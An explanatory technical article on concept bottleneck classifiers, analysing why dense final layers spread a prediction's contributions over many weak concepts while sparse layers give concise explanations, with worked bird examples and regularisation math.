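# Diffuse and concise concept explanations: how dense final layers spread a prediction over many weak concepts

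## Models that predict through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first scores an input on a set of named concepts, such as "black mask across eyes" or "white wingbars", and then computes its prediction from those scores alone. Each prediction can therefore be explained by listing the concepts and how much each one added to the winning class's score. Most of these models classify images, but the design also works for text. *What's in the Bottle* (Knab, Steinmann et al., 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of rating a restaurant review through concepts like "overpriced" and "amazing flavors". In some models the top five concepts account for nearly the whole score, while in others the top ten account for almost none of it, and the difference depends largely on how the last layer connects concepts to classes.

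*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave these models their name. Systems from 2009 had already recognised faces and animals through human-chosen attributes, but they fell out of favour once end-to-end neural networks, which go straight from pixels to answer, became more accurate. Koh and colleagues give the example of a radiologist grading arthritis from a knee x-ray. She may want to know whether the grade rests on a narrow joint space, or what the grade would become if an apparent bone spur were only an artefact. Unlike an ordinary network, a bottleneck model has a number for "bone spur" that she can overwrite to see how the grade changes. Predicting through concepts also did not reduce accuracy much. On the x-rays, the bottleneck models were slightly more accurate than a standard network, and on bird photographs the best of them got 19.9% of the test images wrong,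 compared with 17.5% for the standard network.

### One photograph, four steps

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) includes the explanation its model, M-CBM, gives for a photograph of a great grey shrike, a grey and white bird with a black band through the eye. The model uses 278 concepts to choose among 200 species.

The photograph first goes through the backbone, a network that turns an image into a feature vector. Here the backbone is a ResNet-18, a standard image network already trained on birds, and the vector has 512 entries, none of which has a name.

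The concept layer turns those 512 numbers into 278 concept scores. In most of these models the layer is a single linear map, so each concept's score is a sum of the 512 features weighted by that concept's own weights. M-CBM then standardises the scores by subtracting each concept's mean over the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. A score of zero then means a typical amount of the concept for this dataset, not its absence. A negative score means less of the concept than usual, and explanations show NOT before the concept's name.

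The final layer is linear too. It has room for one weight per pair of concept and class, which makes 278 × 200 = 55,600 here. To get the class score (or logit) of a species, it multiplies every concept score by the matching weight, adds up the products and adds a constant for the species. Each product is that concept's contribution to that class. For the shrike they were:

| Concept | Contribution to "Great Grey Shrike" |
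|---|---|
| black mask across eyes | +4.64 |
| gray body with white underparts | +1.75 |
| white wingbars on gray wings | +1.60 |
| dark cap with pale cheek | +0.30 |
| light gray body, black wings | +0.23 |
| the other 273 concepts together | 0.0 |

The final step is the softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each class score and divides each result by the sum of the results over all classes. This turns the 200 scores into 200 probabilities that sum to one, and the shrike's probability was 0.70. The softmax never changes which class ranks first, so explanations of this kind account for the class score rather than the probability.

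In symbols, close to those of Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, with $x$ the image and the standardising step left out:

$$z = \phi(x), \qquad c = W_c\,z, \qquad s = W_F\,c + b_F, \qquad p_y = \frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{s_{y'}}}$$

Here $\phi$ is the backbone, $z$ the feature vector, $c$ the concept scores, $s$ the class scores and $p_y$ the probability of class $y$.

Only the part of the model after $c$ can be inspected. As De Santis and colleagues concede, the computation from pixels to concept scores remains a black box, and a score may track something other than the concept it is named after. However, users can change a prediction by editing the concept scores. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) show a photograph of a kitchen strainer that their model labelled "poke bonnet", a kind of hat. When they changed the score for the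 concept "a hat" from 2.70 to zero and left everything else the same, the prediction became "strainer".

Koh and colleagues trained the two stages in several ways, including jointly. Most later models that learn a concept layer fit that layer first, freeze it, and then fit the final layer on its outputs. This lets researchers fit several final layers, dense or sparse, on the same concepts and compare the resulting explanations.

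### Where the concepts come from

A person or an automated system has to supply the list of concepts. Knab and colleagues distinguish choosing and defining the concepts from connecting each one to the data so that the model can detect it. Earlier papers tended not to separate these two jobs.

In the 2020 models, people did both. The bird photographs come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which has 11,788 images of 200 species, with crowdworkers' labels for 312 attributes such as wing colour and head pattern. Koh and colleagues used 112 of the attributes and cleaned the labels by majority vote, so if more than half of the crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, all crows were. For the x-rays, they used ten clinical variables that radiologists had assessed. Labels like these are expensive, and cheap ones are noisy. A single non-expert labelled each CUB attribute, and it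 is hard to tell a red belly from a rufous one.

Language models removed most of the manual work. To build their "label-free" model, LF-CBM, Oikarinen and colleagues prompted GPT-3 for the features that matter most for recognising each class, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then dropped phrases longer than 30 characters, phrases so close to a class name that the explanation would be circular, near-duplicates, and concepts that the training images did not seem to contain. For CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, this reduced the list from 177 concepts to 147.

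They used CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned pictures, to connect the phrases to images. CLIP gives any image and phrase a similarity score. They trained the concept layer so that each concept's score rises and falls with CLIP's score for the same phrase, and discarded the concepts whose scores didn't follow CLIP's.

Three other models that recur in the literature also start from a language model's list:

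- LaBo, from Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, collects 500 GPT-3 sentences per class, cuts them into shorter phrases and keeps a varied, discriminating selection, by default 50 per class. It has no trained concept layer: CLIP's similarity is the concept score.
- LM4CV, the name later papers give to the method of Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, searches a large GPT-3 list for a very short one. With 32 attributes in total it classified the 200 CUB species at about 60% accuracy.
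- VLG-CBM, from Srivastava and colleagues, runs an object detector over the training images to draw a box around each candidate concept. Concepts that never earn a confident box drop out, and the boxes supply the labels for training the concept layer.

A third source of concepts is the network itself. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild another network's feature vectors from hidden units, which usually outnumber the features. A training penalty leaves only a few units active for any one input. Each unit then tends to respond to one recognisable thing, which a person or a program can try to name.

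Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, used this to build DN-CBM. They trained the autoencoder once, on CLIP's features for a general image collection, and named each unit with the closest match among 20,000 common English words. The same units work for any classification task. M-CBM, the model from the shrike example, applies the autoencoder to the backbone of the task at hand. GPT-4.1 looks at images that do and do not activate a unit and proposes a phrase, such as "black mask across eyes". De Santis and colleagues treat that phrase as a hypothesis about the unit. They have GPT-4.1 label up to about a thousand images for the phrase, at roughly 14 US cents per concept, and train a new concept layer on the labels instead of using the unit's activity as the concept score.

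### Dense layers, sparse layers and the size of the list

A final layer is dense when nearly all of its weights are nonzero, and sparse when most are exactly zero. Some of the six recurring models have dense final layers, and others have sparse ones.

LaBo and LM4CV have dense final layers. LaBo passes its weights through a softmax, which makes them all positive, so every concept counts towards every class. LM4CV fits an ordinary linear classifier on its short list of concepts. LF-CBM, VLG-CBM and M-CBM have sparse final layers, fitted with a penalty that pushes weights to exactly zero. In LF-CBM, each class keeps between 25 and 35 nonzero weights. On ImageNet, 34,550 of its roughly 4.5 million weights are nonzero.

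DN-CBM is harder to classify as sparse or dense. Rao and colleagues trained its final layer with a penalty on the size of the weights, but they also tried a penalty of zero and kept whichever setting scored best on held-out data. Their general-purpose optimiser shrinks weights without reliably setting them to exactly zero. For one experiment that needed a truly sparse layer, they kept the five largest weights per class and deleted the rest.

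Besides CUB, two other datasets recur, ImageNet and ISIC2018. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 everyday classes, from dog breeds to modems. ISIC2018 has about 10,000 training images of pigmented skin lesions, taken through a dermatoscope, in seven diagnostic classes of very unequal size. The table gives the number of concepts each model uses on the three datasets. The figures for LF-CBM, VLG-CBM, DN-CBM and M-CBM come from De Santis and colleagues, who trained all four for comparison. Their VLG-CBM is a variant that checks every concept against every image.

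| Model | Source of the concepts | Final layer | CUB | ISIC2018 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LF-CBM | GPT-3 | sparse | 208 | 35 | 4,523 |
| LaBo | GPT-3 | dense | 10,000 | – | 50,000 |
| LM4CV | GPT-3, then a search for a short list | dense | 32 and up | – | – |
| VLG-CBM (variant) | language model and object detector | sparse | 535 | 80 | – |
| DN-CBM | sparse autoencoder on CLIP | penalised, not reliably sparse | 8,192 or 4,096 | 8,192 or 4,096 | 8,192 or 4,096 |
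| M-CBM | sparse autoencoder on the task's own backbone | sparse | 278 | 73 | 2,648 |

LaBo's counts are its default of 50 concepts per class times the number of classes. DN-CBM's counts depend on which version of CLIP it uses, not on the task, so a model that sorts skin lesions into seven kinds can have 8,192 concepts. The counts for the language-model methods vary a little between runs. When Oikarinen and colleagues generated the ImageNet list a second time, they got 4,380 concepts instead of 4,523, with nearly the same accuracy.

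The size of a model's concept list does not determine the length of its explanations, so LM4CV's short list does not by itself make it the most readable model in the table. Yan and colleagues argue that shorter lists are easier to read, since nobody will check thousands of attributes by hand. But a sparse layer over 4,523 concepts may use thirty of them for a given class, while a dense layer over 32 concepts uses all 32 for every class, relevant or not. Srivastava and colleagues criticize LM4CV for this and add that such a short list may leave out important concepts.

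### Linear, named and unreadable

The field has grown quickly. Of the more than 100 works Knab and colleagues reviewed, two date from 2020, 11 from 2023, 33 from 2024 and 50 from 2025. But the basic definition has barely changed since 2020, and *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (November 2026) still describes a head that predicts the class from the concepts alone. According to the survey, the continuing difficulty is finding a concept set that is sufficient for the task and small enough for people to inspect. If the concepts miss something the task needs, accuracy falls. Adding concepts restores accuracy, but it makes the list longer and leaves more room for information leakage, where the scores carry information about the class that the concepts' names do not describe.

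A model can be linear in named concepts and still give an explanation that people can't follow. Oikarinen and colleagues refitted the final layer of their ImageNet model without the sparsity penalty and plotted the explanation for a photograph of a toy poodle, which the model labelled "miniature poodle" with 96% confidence. The chart has bars for the ten or so largest contributions, among them "long, curly hair" but also "a marshmallow" and "a cygnet", and one bar for the sum of 4,512 other concepts. The ten largest explain almost none of the decision, and Oikarinen and colleagues call the dense model "practically uninterpretable". Every term in the sum has a name and an exact value, but the explanation is diffuse, meaning that the concepts outside any short list account for a large share of the total absolute contribution. The shrike's explanation is concise, since a few concepts account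 for nearly all of the total.

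## What one concept contributes to one prediction

The numbers beside the shrike's concepts, and the bars in the toy poodle's chart, are contributions. For concept $k$, class $j$ and image $x$, with $c_k(x)$ the score as it enters the final layer and $w_{jk}$ the weight, Srivastava and colleagues define the contribution as

$$a_{jk}(x) = w_{jk}\,c_k(x)$$

With the class's constant, or bias, $b_j$, the contributions add up to the class score:

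$$s_j(x) = b_j + \sum_k a_{jk}(x)$$

This is an identity, so a list of contributions involves no approximation, though it can be too long to read. LIME and SHAP, two widely used tools that rate the importance of pixels, rely on a local approximation of the network and so, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out, are not always accurate. The identity holds for both dense and sparse layers. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses it with a dense layer in the model EA-CBM. Each concept score in EA-CBM is the average of a map over a 16 × 16 grid of image patches, so a concept's contribution can also be divided among the 256 patches.

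A concept's contribution is also exactly how much the class score falls if someone sets that concept's score to zero and leaves the rest alone. The edit that changed LF-CBM's prediction from "poke bonnet" back to "strainer" worked in this way, by removing the contribution of "a hat" to every class.

### Four concepts and two shrikes

A made-up model has four concepts and two species, the great grey shrike and the loggerhead shrike. The species look much alike, and both have a black mask. The photograph shows a great grey shrike with a twig in front of its bill. The concept scores are standardised, so zero is the training average.

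| Concept | Score | Weight, great grey | Contribution, great grey | Weight, loggerhead | Contribution, loggerhead | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| black eye mask | +2.0 | +1.5 | +3.0 | +1.4 | +2.8 | +0.2 |
| pale grey back | +1.5 | +1.0 | +1.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 | +2.1 |
| red breast | −0.5 | −0.8 | +0.4 | −0.8 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| hooked bill | −1.0 | +0.6 | −0.6 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| bias | | | −0.3 | | −0.1 | −0.2 |
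| **class score** | | | **4.0** | | **2.3** | **1.7** |

The softmax turns a lead of 1.7 into a probability of about 85% for the great grey shrike.

A concept's contribution is positive when its score and weight have the same sign. The mask is present and counts toward the species, so it adds 3.0. The red breast counts against the species, so its absence adds 0.4. The contribution is negative when the signs differ. The pale back is present but counts against the loggerhead, and the hooked bill counts toward both species but the twig hides it.

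The word NOT before a concept means that its score is negative. Without it, "red breast: +0.4" would suggest that the model had detected a red breast. The sign of the number is the sign of the contribution, which can be positive, as in "NOT red breast: +0.4", or negative, as in "NOT hooked bill: −0.6".

Srivastava and colleagues take a negative score to mean that the concept does not appear in the image. That is a little too strong, since zero is only the average. Suppose that a concept is either present or absent and that it appears in a share $p$ of the training images. After standardising, the two possible scores are

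$$\text{present: } \sqrt{\tfrac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad \text{absent: } -\sqrt{\tfrac{p}{1-p}}$$

A concept found in 2% of images scores +7.0 when present and −0.14 when absent. For one found in 80% of images, the scores are +0.5 and −2.0. The absence of a rare concept therefore has little effect on a prediction, while the absence of a common one can have a larger effect than its presence would. Real concept scores are graded, so a bird whose wing bars are only fainter than average can also get "NOT white wingbars".

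How often these entries appear depends on the model. On the CUB bird photographs, Srivastava and colleagues counted the NOT entries among 28,950 top-five contributions for each model. LF-CBM had 6,687 (23.1%) and VLG-CBM had 162 (0.56%). They consider such entries less informative, and one of LF-CBM's explanations supports this. For a brightly coloured songbird, four of its five largest contributions are "NOT a brown and white color scheme", "NOT white and black coloration", "NOT a black bib with white stripes" and "NOT a black and white color scheme". These mostly repeat one observation, which is true of many birds. But a NOT entry can be informative if a similar species would have shown the missing feature, because its absence then helps tell the two apart.

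### Moving the zero point

The training average is only one possible place for zero, and the choice changes every contribution while changing no prediction. Add a constant $m_k$ to the score of each concept, for all images, and lower each class's bias to make up for it:

$$c'_k = c_k + m_k, \qquad b'_j = b_j - \sum_k w_{jk}\,m_k$$

The new class score is

$$s'_j = b'_j + \sum_k w_{jk}(c_k + m_k) = b_j + \sum_k w_{jk}\,c_k = s_j$$

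All class scores and probabilities are the same as before, but each contribution has changed by $w_{jk}m_k$, which can be any amount as long as the weight isn't zero.

In the shrike example, adding 0.5 to the "red breast" score makes it zero for this photograph, so the entry "NOT red breast: +0.4" disappears and both biases rise by 0.4. Adding 10 to the "pale grey back" score, by contrast, makes that concept contribute 11.5 to the great grey shrike, nearly four times as much as the mask, and the bias drops to −10.3. A model with uncentred scores can have a zero point like this without anyone choosing it.

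*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) uses the same algebra on ordinary networks. It adds a constant vector to every input image and corrects the first layer's biases to compensate, which gives two networks with the same weights and predictions. It then compares the attributions that explanation methods produce for the two. The gradient, meaning how fast the output changes as an input changes, is the same for both networks. In a concept bottleneck model, the gradient of a class score with respect to a concept score is the weight, so moving the zero of the concept scores changes the products of weight and score but not the weights.

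This problem affects all models that add up separate terms. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) describes it for two terms, where adding a constant to one and subtracting it from the other leaves the total the same for every input. A common remedy, used in the additive network GAMI-Net, is to make every term average zero over the data and put the remainder into an explicit bias. Standardising the concept scores does this for a bottleneck model. The bias of a class is then its score for an image that is average on every concept, and a contribution measures how far one image departs from that average. Centring makes the contributions unique, but they still depend on the dataset used to compute the average. For example, a model trained only on shrikes would give the black mask a score near zero for nearly every bird.

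Other models define zero differently. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) scales each CLIP similarity so that the lowest value in the training set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Zero then means the lowest similarity found in any training image, so with a linear layer on top, hardly any entry would be marked NOT. LaBo uses CLIP's similarities unscaled, so its zero is where the image vector and the phrase vector are at right angles, which has no obvious meaning for an image of a bird. Contributions from models with different zeros are not comparable, even when the concepts have the same names.

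The unit in which a concept's scores are measured does not affect its contributions, because dividing the scores by their standard deviation and multiplying the concept's weights by the same number leaves each product of score and weight unchanged. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) writes a concept score as the length of the image's feature vector, times the length of the concept's weight vector, times the cosine of the angle between them. Only the angle reflects how well the image matches the concept, and the paper concludes that the two lengths dominate the scores in standard models. Standardising the scores cancels the length of the concept's vector, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to it, but does not cancel the length of the image's vector. A photograph with an unusually long feature vector can therefore have many inflated scores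 at once, which inflate its contributions. Removing both lengths severely reduced the models' performance.

### What every class shares

Zero points aside, the weights themselves are not unique. Add the same number $v_k$ to the weights that run from concept $k$ to every class, and do this for each concept:

$$w'_{jk} = w_{jk} + v_k \quad\Rightarrow\quad s'_j = s_j + \sum_k v_k\,c_k = s_j + t(x)$$

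The extra term $t(x)$ varies from image to image, but for a given image it is the same for all classes. In the softmax, it multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $e^{t(x)}$, which cancels:

$$p'_j = \frac{e^{s_j + t}}{\sum_i e^{s_i + t}} = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}} = p_j$$

Subtracting 1.4 from both mask weights in the example shrinks the mask's contribution to the great grey shrike from +3.0 to +0.2 and reduces its contribution to the loggerhead to zero. The pale grey back is now the largest contribution. The class scores become 1.2 and −0.5, which are still 1.7 apart, so the probability is still 85%. Two models can therefore give the same predictions on every photograph even though the concept that contributes most is different in each.

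*Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (2018) derives this for the wider family of models in which each class score is a sum of functions of single inputs. It argues that plots of these functions can mislead. A rising function for one class suggests that the class becomes more likely, but its probability falls if the other classes' functions rise faster. The paper adjusts the model after training so that the plots and the probabilities agree, which is possible because all the shifted versions make the same predictions.

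Training usually settles on one version, and since the predictions don't depend on $v_k$, only the penalty on the weights can determine which. A penalty on squared weights makes each concept's weights average zero across the classes. A penalty on absolute weights, which is nearly all of LF-CBM's penalty, makes their median zero instead, so a concept has no weight for the typical class and nonzero weights for a few. This convention is sensible and partly explains why sparse explanations look tidy, but it only favors small weights and isn't evidence of what the model relied on.

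Subtracting one class from another removes the ambiguity:

$$a_{jk} - a_{lk} = (w_{jk} - w_{lk})\,c_k, \qquad \sum_k (a_{jk} - a_{lk}) + (b_j - b_l) = s_j - s_l = \ln\frac{p_j}{p_l}$$

Anything added equally to both classes' scores cancels out, and the total is the logarithm of the odds between the two classes. The mask makes up more than half of the total absolute contribution to the great grey shrike, but it contributes only 0.2 to the comparison with the loggerhead in the last column of the shrike table. The pale back contributes 2.1 and practically decides the comparison, while "NOT red breast" contributes nothing.

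The mask helps explain why an image looks like a shrike to the model, while the difference helps explain why the model chose this shrike over another. Since a classifier always chooses between classes, the difference is often the better quantity. However, it requires choosing a rival class, normally the runner-up, and with 200 species there are 199 candidates. The list can also be longer because it includes concepts used by either class, so two classes with five nonzero weights each can need ten concepts.

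The difference still depends on the zero point. To get rid of that as well, compare two images too:

$$(w_{jk} - w_{lk})\,\bigl(c_k(x) - c_k(x')\bigr)$$

Neither kind of shift changes this number. With standardised scores, the ordinary difference already has this form, with the average training image as $x'$. An explanation therefore has a definite meaning if it states its zero point and its rival class. Most published explanations state neither and show only the contributions to the winning class.

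### Three photographs in three models

The appendix to Srivastava and colleagues' paper gives such lists for three bird photographs, each explained by LF-CBM, LM4CV and LaBo. Each list shows the top five concepts for the predicted species and the sum of all the other concepts' contributions. The bird descriptions below come from the concepts in these lists.

| Photograph | LF-CBM, top five | LF-CBM, others | LM4CV, largest concept | LM4CV, others | LaBo, top five | LaBo, others |
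|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| many-coloured songbird | 7.10 | 4.22 | 101.08 | −171.50 | 0.10 | 41.25 |
| goldfinch-like bird | 7.18 | 5.12 | 93.11 | −172.32 | 0.10 | 41.69 |
| yellow-headed bird | 5.50 | 5.53 | 141.48 | −257.02 | 0.10 | 42.29 |

For comparison, VLG-CBM's list for a bobolink, a black and white songbird, reads 4.30, 1.94, 0.27, 0.07 and 0.01, with 0.03 for everything else.

LF-CBM has a sparse final layer, but its top five concepts leave out 37%, 42% and 50% of the summed contributions. With 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, that remainder would consist of small contributions from 20 to 30 concepts. For the yellow-headed bird, the fifth concept contributes 0.76, and the concepts below it contribute 5.53 in total. None of them can contribute more than the fifth, so there must be at least eight, and a complete account of the prediction needs at least 13 concepts.

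For the many-coloured songbird, LM4CV's four largest contributions add up to about +376, and the concepts outside the top five add up to −171.50. The top five therefore account for between 158% and 184% of the summed contributions. The share exceeds 100% because positive and negative contributions partly cancel in the sum. Contributions can also cancel within the remainder, so −171.50 might be the sum of 20 small negatives, or of +800 and −971.50, and even a remainder of zero doesn't prove that the omitted concepts did nothing. This is why measures of concentration, such as the number of contributing concepts (NCC), add up absolute values.

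When positive and negative contributions cancel, the remainder also depends on how the top five concepts are chosen. Another chart in the same appendix covers the same model and photographs, but its lists can also include large negative contributions, such as "distinctive white throat" at −76.91. With these lists, two of LM4CV's three remainders change to −34.89 and 113.93, the second of which was previously negative.

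Srivastava and colleagues suspect that the dense layer causes the negative contributions, since it also connects each species to irrelevant concepts. Concept scores that are far from zero for every image could also produce them, because each contribution would then be mostly a fixed amount that the other concepts have to cancel. A version of LM4CV with only five concepts fits this second explanation. Its contributions are 382.61, 95.61, 51.36, −36.48 and −243.90 for the many-coloured songbird, and 344.38, 87.41, 39.26, −34.77 and −227.34 for the goldfinch-like bird. They are similar even though the birds are very different. The model may have assigned both birds to the same species, which would be unsurprising because it classified only 3.6% of the bird photographs correctly with five concepts.

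### LaBo's 10,000 small amounts

For three birds that have little in common, LaBo's top five concepts each contribute 0.02, and the rest together contribute 41 to 42. These near-equal totals suggest that much of the score is an offset unrelated to the bird, but this depends on how LaBo scales its scores and weights.

Yang and colleagues take the dot product of CLIP's image vector and phrase vector as the concept score, without subtracting a mean. CLIP's similarities tend to be positive and close together, so write each one as a common level $m$ plus a small deviation $d_k(x)$. The class score (LaBo has no bias) becomes

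$$s_j = m\sum_k w_{jk} + \sum_k w_{jk}\,d_k(x)$$

According to the paper's text, the softmax on the weights runs over the concepts. Each species' weights then add up to one, so the first term adds exactly $m$ to every species' score and doesn't affect the final softmax. The paper's formula, however, normalises over the classes. Each species' weights then add up to 50 on average (10,000 concepts divided among 200 species), but the sum can differ between species. The first term is a common offset only to the extent that these sums are equal.

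The totals fit neither version neatly. CLIP's vectors normally have length one, so no similarity exceeds 1. Under the text's version, a class score is a weighted average of similarities, so it couldn't exceed 1 either. Multiplying by 100 would give 41 at an average similarity of 0.41, and code that uses CLIP often includes such a factor. On GitHub, rsorbello asked about it in *Why is Cosine Similarity Scaled for Zero-Shot Image Classifcation?* and was told that CLIP learns a scaling parameter during training, capped at 100. Yang and colleagues' description contains no such factor. Under the formula's version, 41 would correspond to an unscaled similarity of about 0.83, which is very high for CLIP. Under either version, a constant factor would enlarge the offset and the deviations by the same proportion, so it can't explain the top five's tiny share.

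There is some indirect evidence for a large offset. Srivastava and colleagues also fitted a sparse final layer to LaBo's concept scores. The new lists include NOT entries, so the scores must have been centred. The contributions now add up to 5.15, 6.31 and 3.22 instead of 41 or 42. The weights also changed, so this is only a hint. A proper test would subtract the runner-up class's contributions from the predicted class's for the same photograph, but the appendix lists only the predicted class's.

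But an offset explains the high total better than it explains the top five concepts' small share of it. If all the scores are nearly equal, each concept's share of the total is nearly its share of the weights, and the offset makes up the same proportion of the top five contributions as of the rest. The small share then shows that the weights are spread over many concepts (the next section discusses why). The average contribution is about 0.004, and the largest are only about five times that. Even if every contribution shown as 0.02 were 0.025 before rounding, at least 1,650 more concepts would be needed to make up the remaining 41.25.

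The exact share of the top five concepts is slightly unclear. Srivastava and colleagues write that LaBo's top five concepts usually account for less than 0.01% of the final prediction, and they left LaBo out of their user study for that reason. Their rounded figures give about 0.24%, or between 0.18% and 0.30% allowing for rounding. The smaller number can't be a share of the class score on this dataset, because the five largest of 10,000 contributions must make up at least 5/10,000, or 0.05%, of a positive total. A share below 0.01% would require more than 50,000 concepts.

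## Why a dense final layer spreads the contributions

LaBo's contributions are tiny because its final layer spreads each species' weight over thousands of concepts, and most dense layers spread weight in a similar way. Ordinary training leaves hardly any weights at exactly zero. Long concept lists also contain near-duplicates, which split a single effect among them. Hundreds of contributions can add up to a large total even if each is negligible.

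### No weight ends up at zero

Fitting a final layer means choosing weights that make the predicted probabilities match the training labels, usually with a penalty on large weights. The most common penalty is $\lambda/2$ times the sum of the squared weights. Statisticians call it ridge, and it is closely related to the "weight decay" of neural-network training. Let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if training image $i$ belongs to class $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $p_{ij}$ be the model's probability for that class. At the best weights the derivative of loss plus penalty is zero, so for $N$ images

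$$w_{jk} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_{ij}-p_{ij})\,c_k(x_i)$$

The bracket is the error the model still makes on image $i$. A weight is therefore zero only if the product of this error and the concept score averages exactly zero over the training set. This almost never happens, even for an irrelevant concept. CUB, for example, has about 30 training photographs per species. A standardised concept unrelated to the species will still average about 0.18 above or below zero on 30 photographs ($1/\sqrt{30}$), and the fit gives it a small weight because of this chance deviation.

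With a penalty on absolute weights, $\lambda|w|$, the weight instead stays at exactly zero as long as the average lies between $-\lambda$ and $+\lambda$, so small chance deviations from zero have no effect. The sparse layers of LF-CBM, VLG-CBM and M-CBM use the elastic net, a mixture of the two penalties in which the absolute-weight penalty dominates.

Other common ways of restraining the weights don't produce zeros either. Dropout randomly switches off inputs during training, so the remaining inputs have to compensate for the missing ones. *Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) shows that dropout amounts to the squared penalty for linear regression on standardised variables. LaBo's softmax can't produce zero weights.

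### One effect, many synonyms

Suppose that $m$ concepts have the same score $c$ on every image, as perfect synonyms would. Together they add $(w_1+\dots+w_m)\,c$ to the class score, so the predictions depend only on the sum of the weights, $b$. The squared penalty also depends on how that sum is divided:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i^2 \;=\; \frac{b^2}{m} \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{m}\Bigl(w_i-\frac{b}{m}\Bigr)^2$$

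For a given $b$, the first term on the right is fixed. The second is zero if every weight equals $b/m$ and positive otherwise. The penalty is therefore smallest when each synonym receives a weight of $b/m$, and each then contributes $bc/m$. If a concept list describes one cue in twelve ways and the cue contributes 3.0 in total, the explanation has twelve entries of 0.25. Any unrelated concept that contributes 0.4 ranks above all of them, so a top-five list can omit the most important cue.

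Hastie also writes that the weights of identical variables add up to the weight that one of them would get alone, and Ogutu, Schulz-Streeck and Piepho (2012), in *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models*, likewise give each of $k$ copies $1/k$ of that weight. This is exact only if $\lambda$ grows in proportion to the number of copies. At a fixed $\lambda$, the penalty on $m$ copies is $b^2/m$ instead of $b^2$, so a repeated cue gets a larger total effect. In a regression where both the concept and the target are standardised and their correlation is $r$, the total is

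$$b = \frac{r}{1+\lambda/m}$$

With $r = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, a single concept gets a weight of 0.25. Ten copies of it get 0.045 each, or 0.45 together. Duplicating a concept therefore increases its total influence on the prediction but moves each copy down the ranked list of concepts.

Without any penalty, the split depends on the initial weights. All copies have the same gradient, so plain gradient descent preserves the initial differences between their weights. If the weights all start near zero, they end up nearly equal.

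The absolute-value penalty is the same for twelve weights of 0.25 as for one of 3.0. Kremers (2024), in *Lasso and Ridge, Model and Coefficient stability*, notes that repeating a variable doesn't change such a model's predictions, although the individual weights may be unstable. Regression with this penalty (the lasso) arbitrarily picks one of several highly correlated variables and ignores the others, according to Ogutu and colleagues. A short explanation may therefore name one synonym when another would have worked equally well.

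Most real near-duplicates are strongly correlated but not identical, so how the weight is split between them depends on the strength of the squared penalty. The table shows a made-up regression with two standardised concepts that correlate at 0.95 with each other, and at 0.60 and 0.55 with the target.

| $\lambda$ | Weight of the first concept | Weight of the second concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.79 | −0.21 |
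| 0.1 | +0.45 | +0.11 |
| 1 | +0.22 | +0.17 |

When two concepts are near-duplicates, a fit without a penalty on the weights can give one of them a negative weight even though it is evidence for the target, because the fit uses the small difference between them. A stronger penalty pulls their weights together. Near-duplicates can therefore lengthen an explanation by sharing an effect or by partly cancelling each other.

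Concept lists contain many near-duplicates. For the many-coloured songbird, LaBo's top five concepts include "beautiful bird with a brightly colored body" and "beautiful bird with a brightly colored plumage". Sparse autoencoders produce duplicates too. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) trained several kinds on the language model GPT-2 Small and counted between 0 and 517 duplicated units, depending on the method, with the highest count amounting to about a sixth of the units.

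Builders of concept bottleneck models usually filter out duplicate concepts by comparing their names. De Santis and colleagues merge two concepts if a language model's embeddings of their names have a cosine similarity above 0.98. But the final layer uses the concepts' scores, not their names. If "black mask" and "hooked bill" always appeared in the same photographs, the layer would split the weight between them as it does between synonyms, and a filter based on names would miss them.

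More generally, concept scores are redundant when they outnumber the backbone features they are computed from. LF-CBM computes its 4,523 ImageNet concept scores from the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, so at most 2,048 of the scores can vary independently. Each class's weights can therefore change in at least 2,475 independent directions without changing any prediction (the bias absorbs any constant). Among these equivalent sets of weights, the squared penalty favours the one with the smallest sum of squares, which normally has a nonzero weight for every concept. The same redundancy allows a dense layer to recover the backbone's features from a long enough list of concepts, whatever the concepts are called.

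### How small contributions add up

As a simple illustration of scale, suppose that the contributions to one class score are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. This choice has some basis, because Hastie explains that using a squared penalty is equivalent to assuming in advance that the weights come from such a distribution. He adds that ridge therefore "expects more variables in the model" than the lasso does.

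The standard deviation doesn't affect the shares, so let it be 1. The concepts whose absolute contribution exceeds a threshold $t$ then hold the following share of the absolute total:

$$\frac{\int_t^\infty x\,e^{-x^2/2}\,dx}{\int_0^\infty x\,e^{-x^2/2}\,dx} = e^{-t^2/2}$$

The integral is easy because $x\,e^{-x^2/2}$ is the derivative of $-e^{-x^2/2}$. To cover 95% of the total, solve $e^{-t^2/2} = 0.95$, which gives $t = \sqrt{-2\ln 0.95} \approx 0.32$. About 75% of normal draws lie more than 0.32 from zero, so covering 95% takes about 75% of the concepts. Other shares follow in the same way:

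| Share of the absolute total | Threshold $t$ | Concepts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.18 | 24% |
| 80% | 0.67 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.46 | 65% |
| 95% | 0.32 | 75% |
| 99% | 0.14 | 89% |

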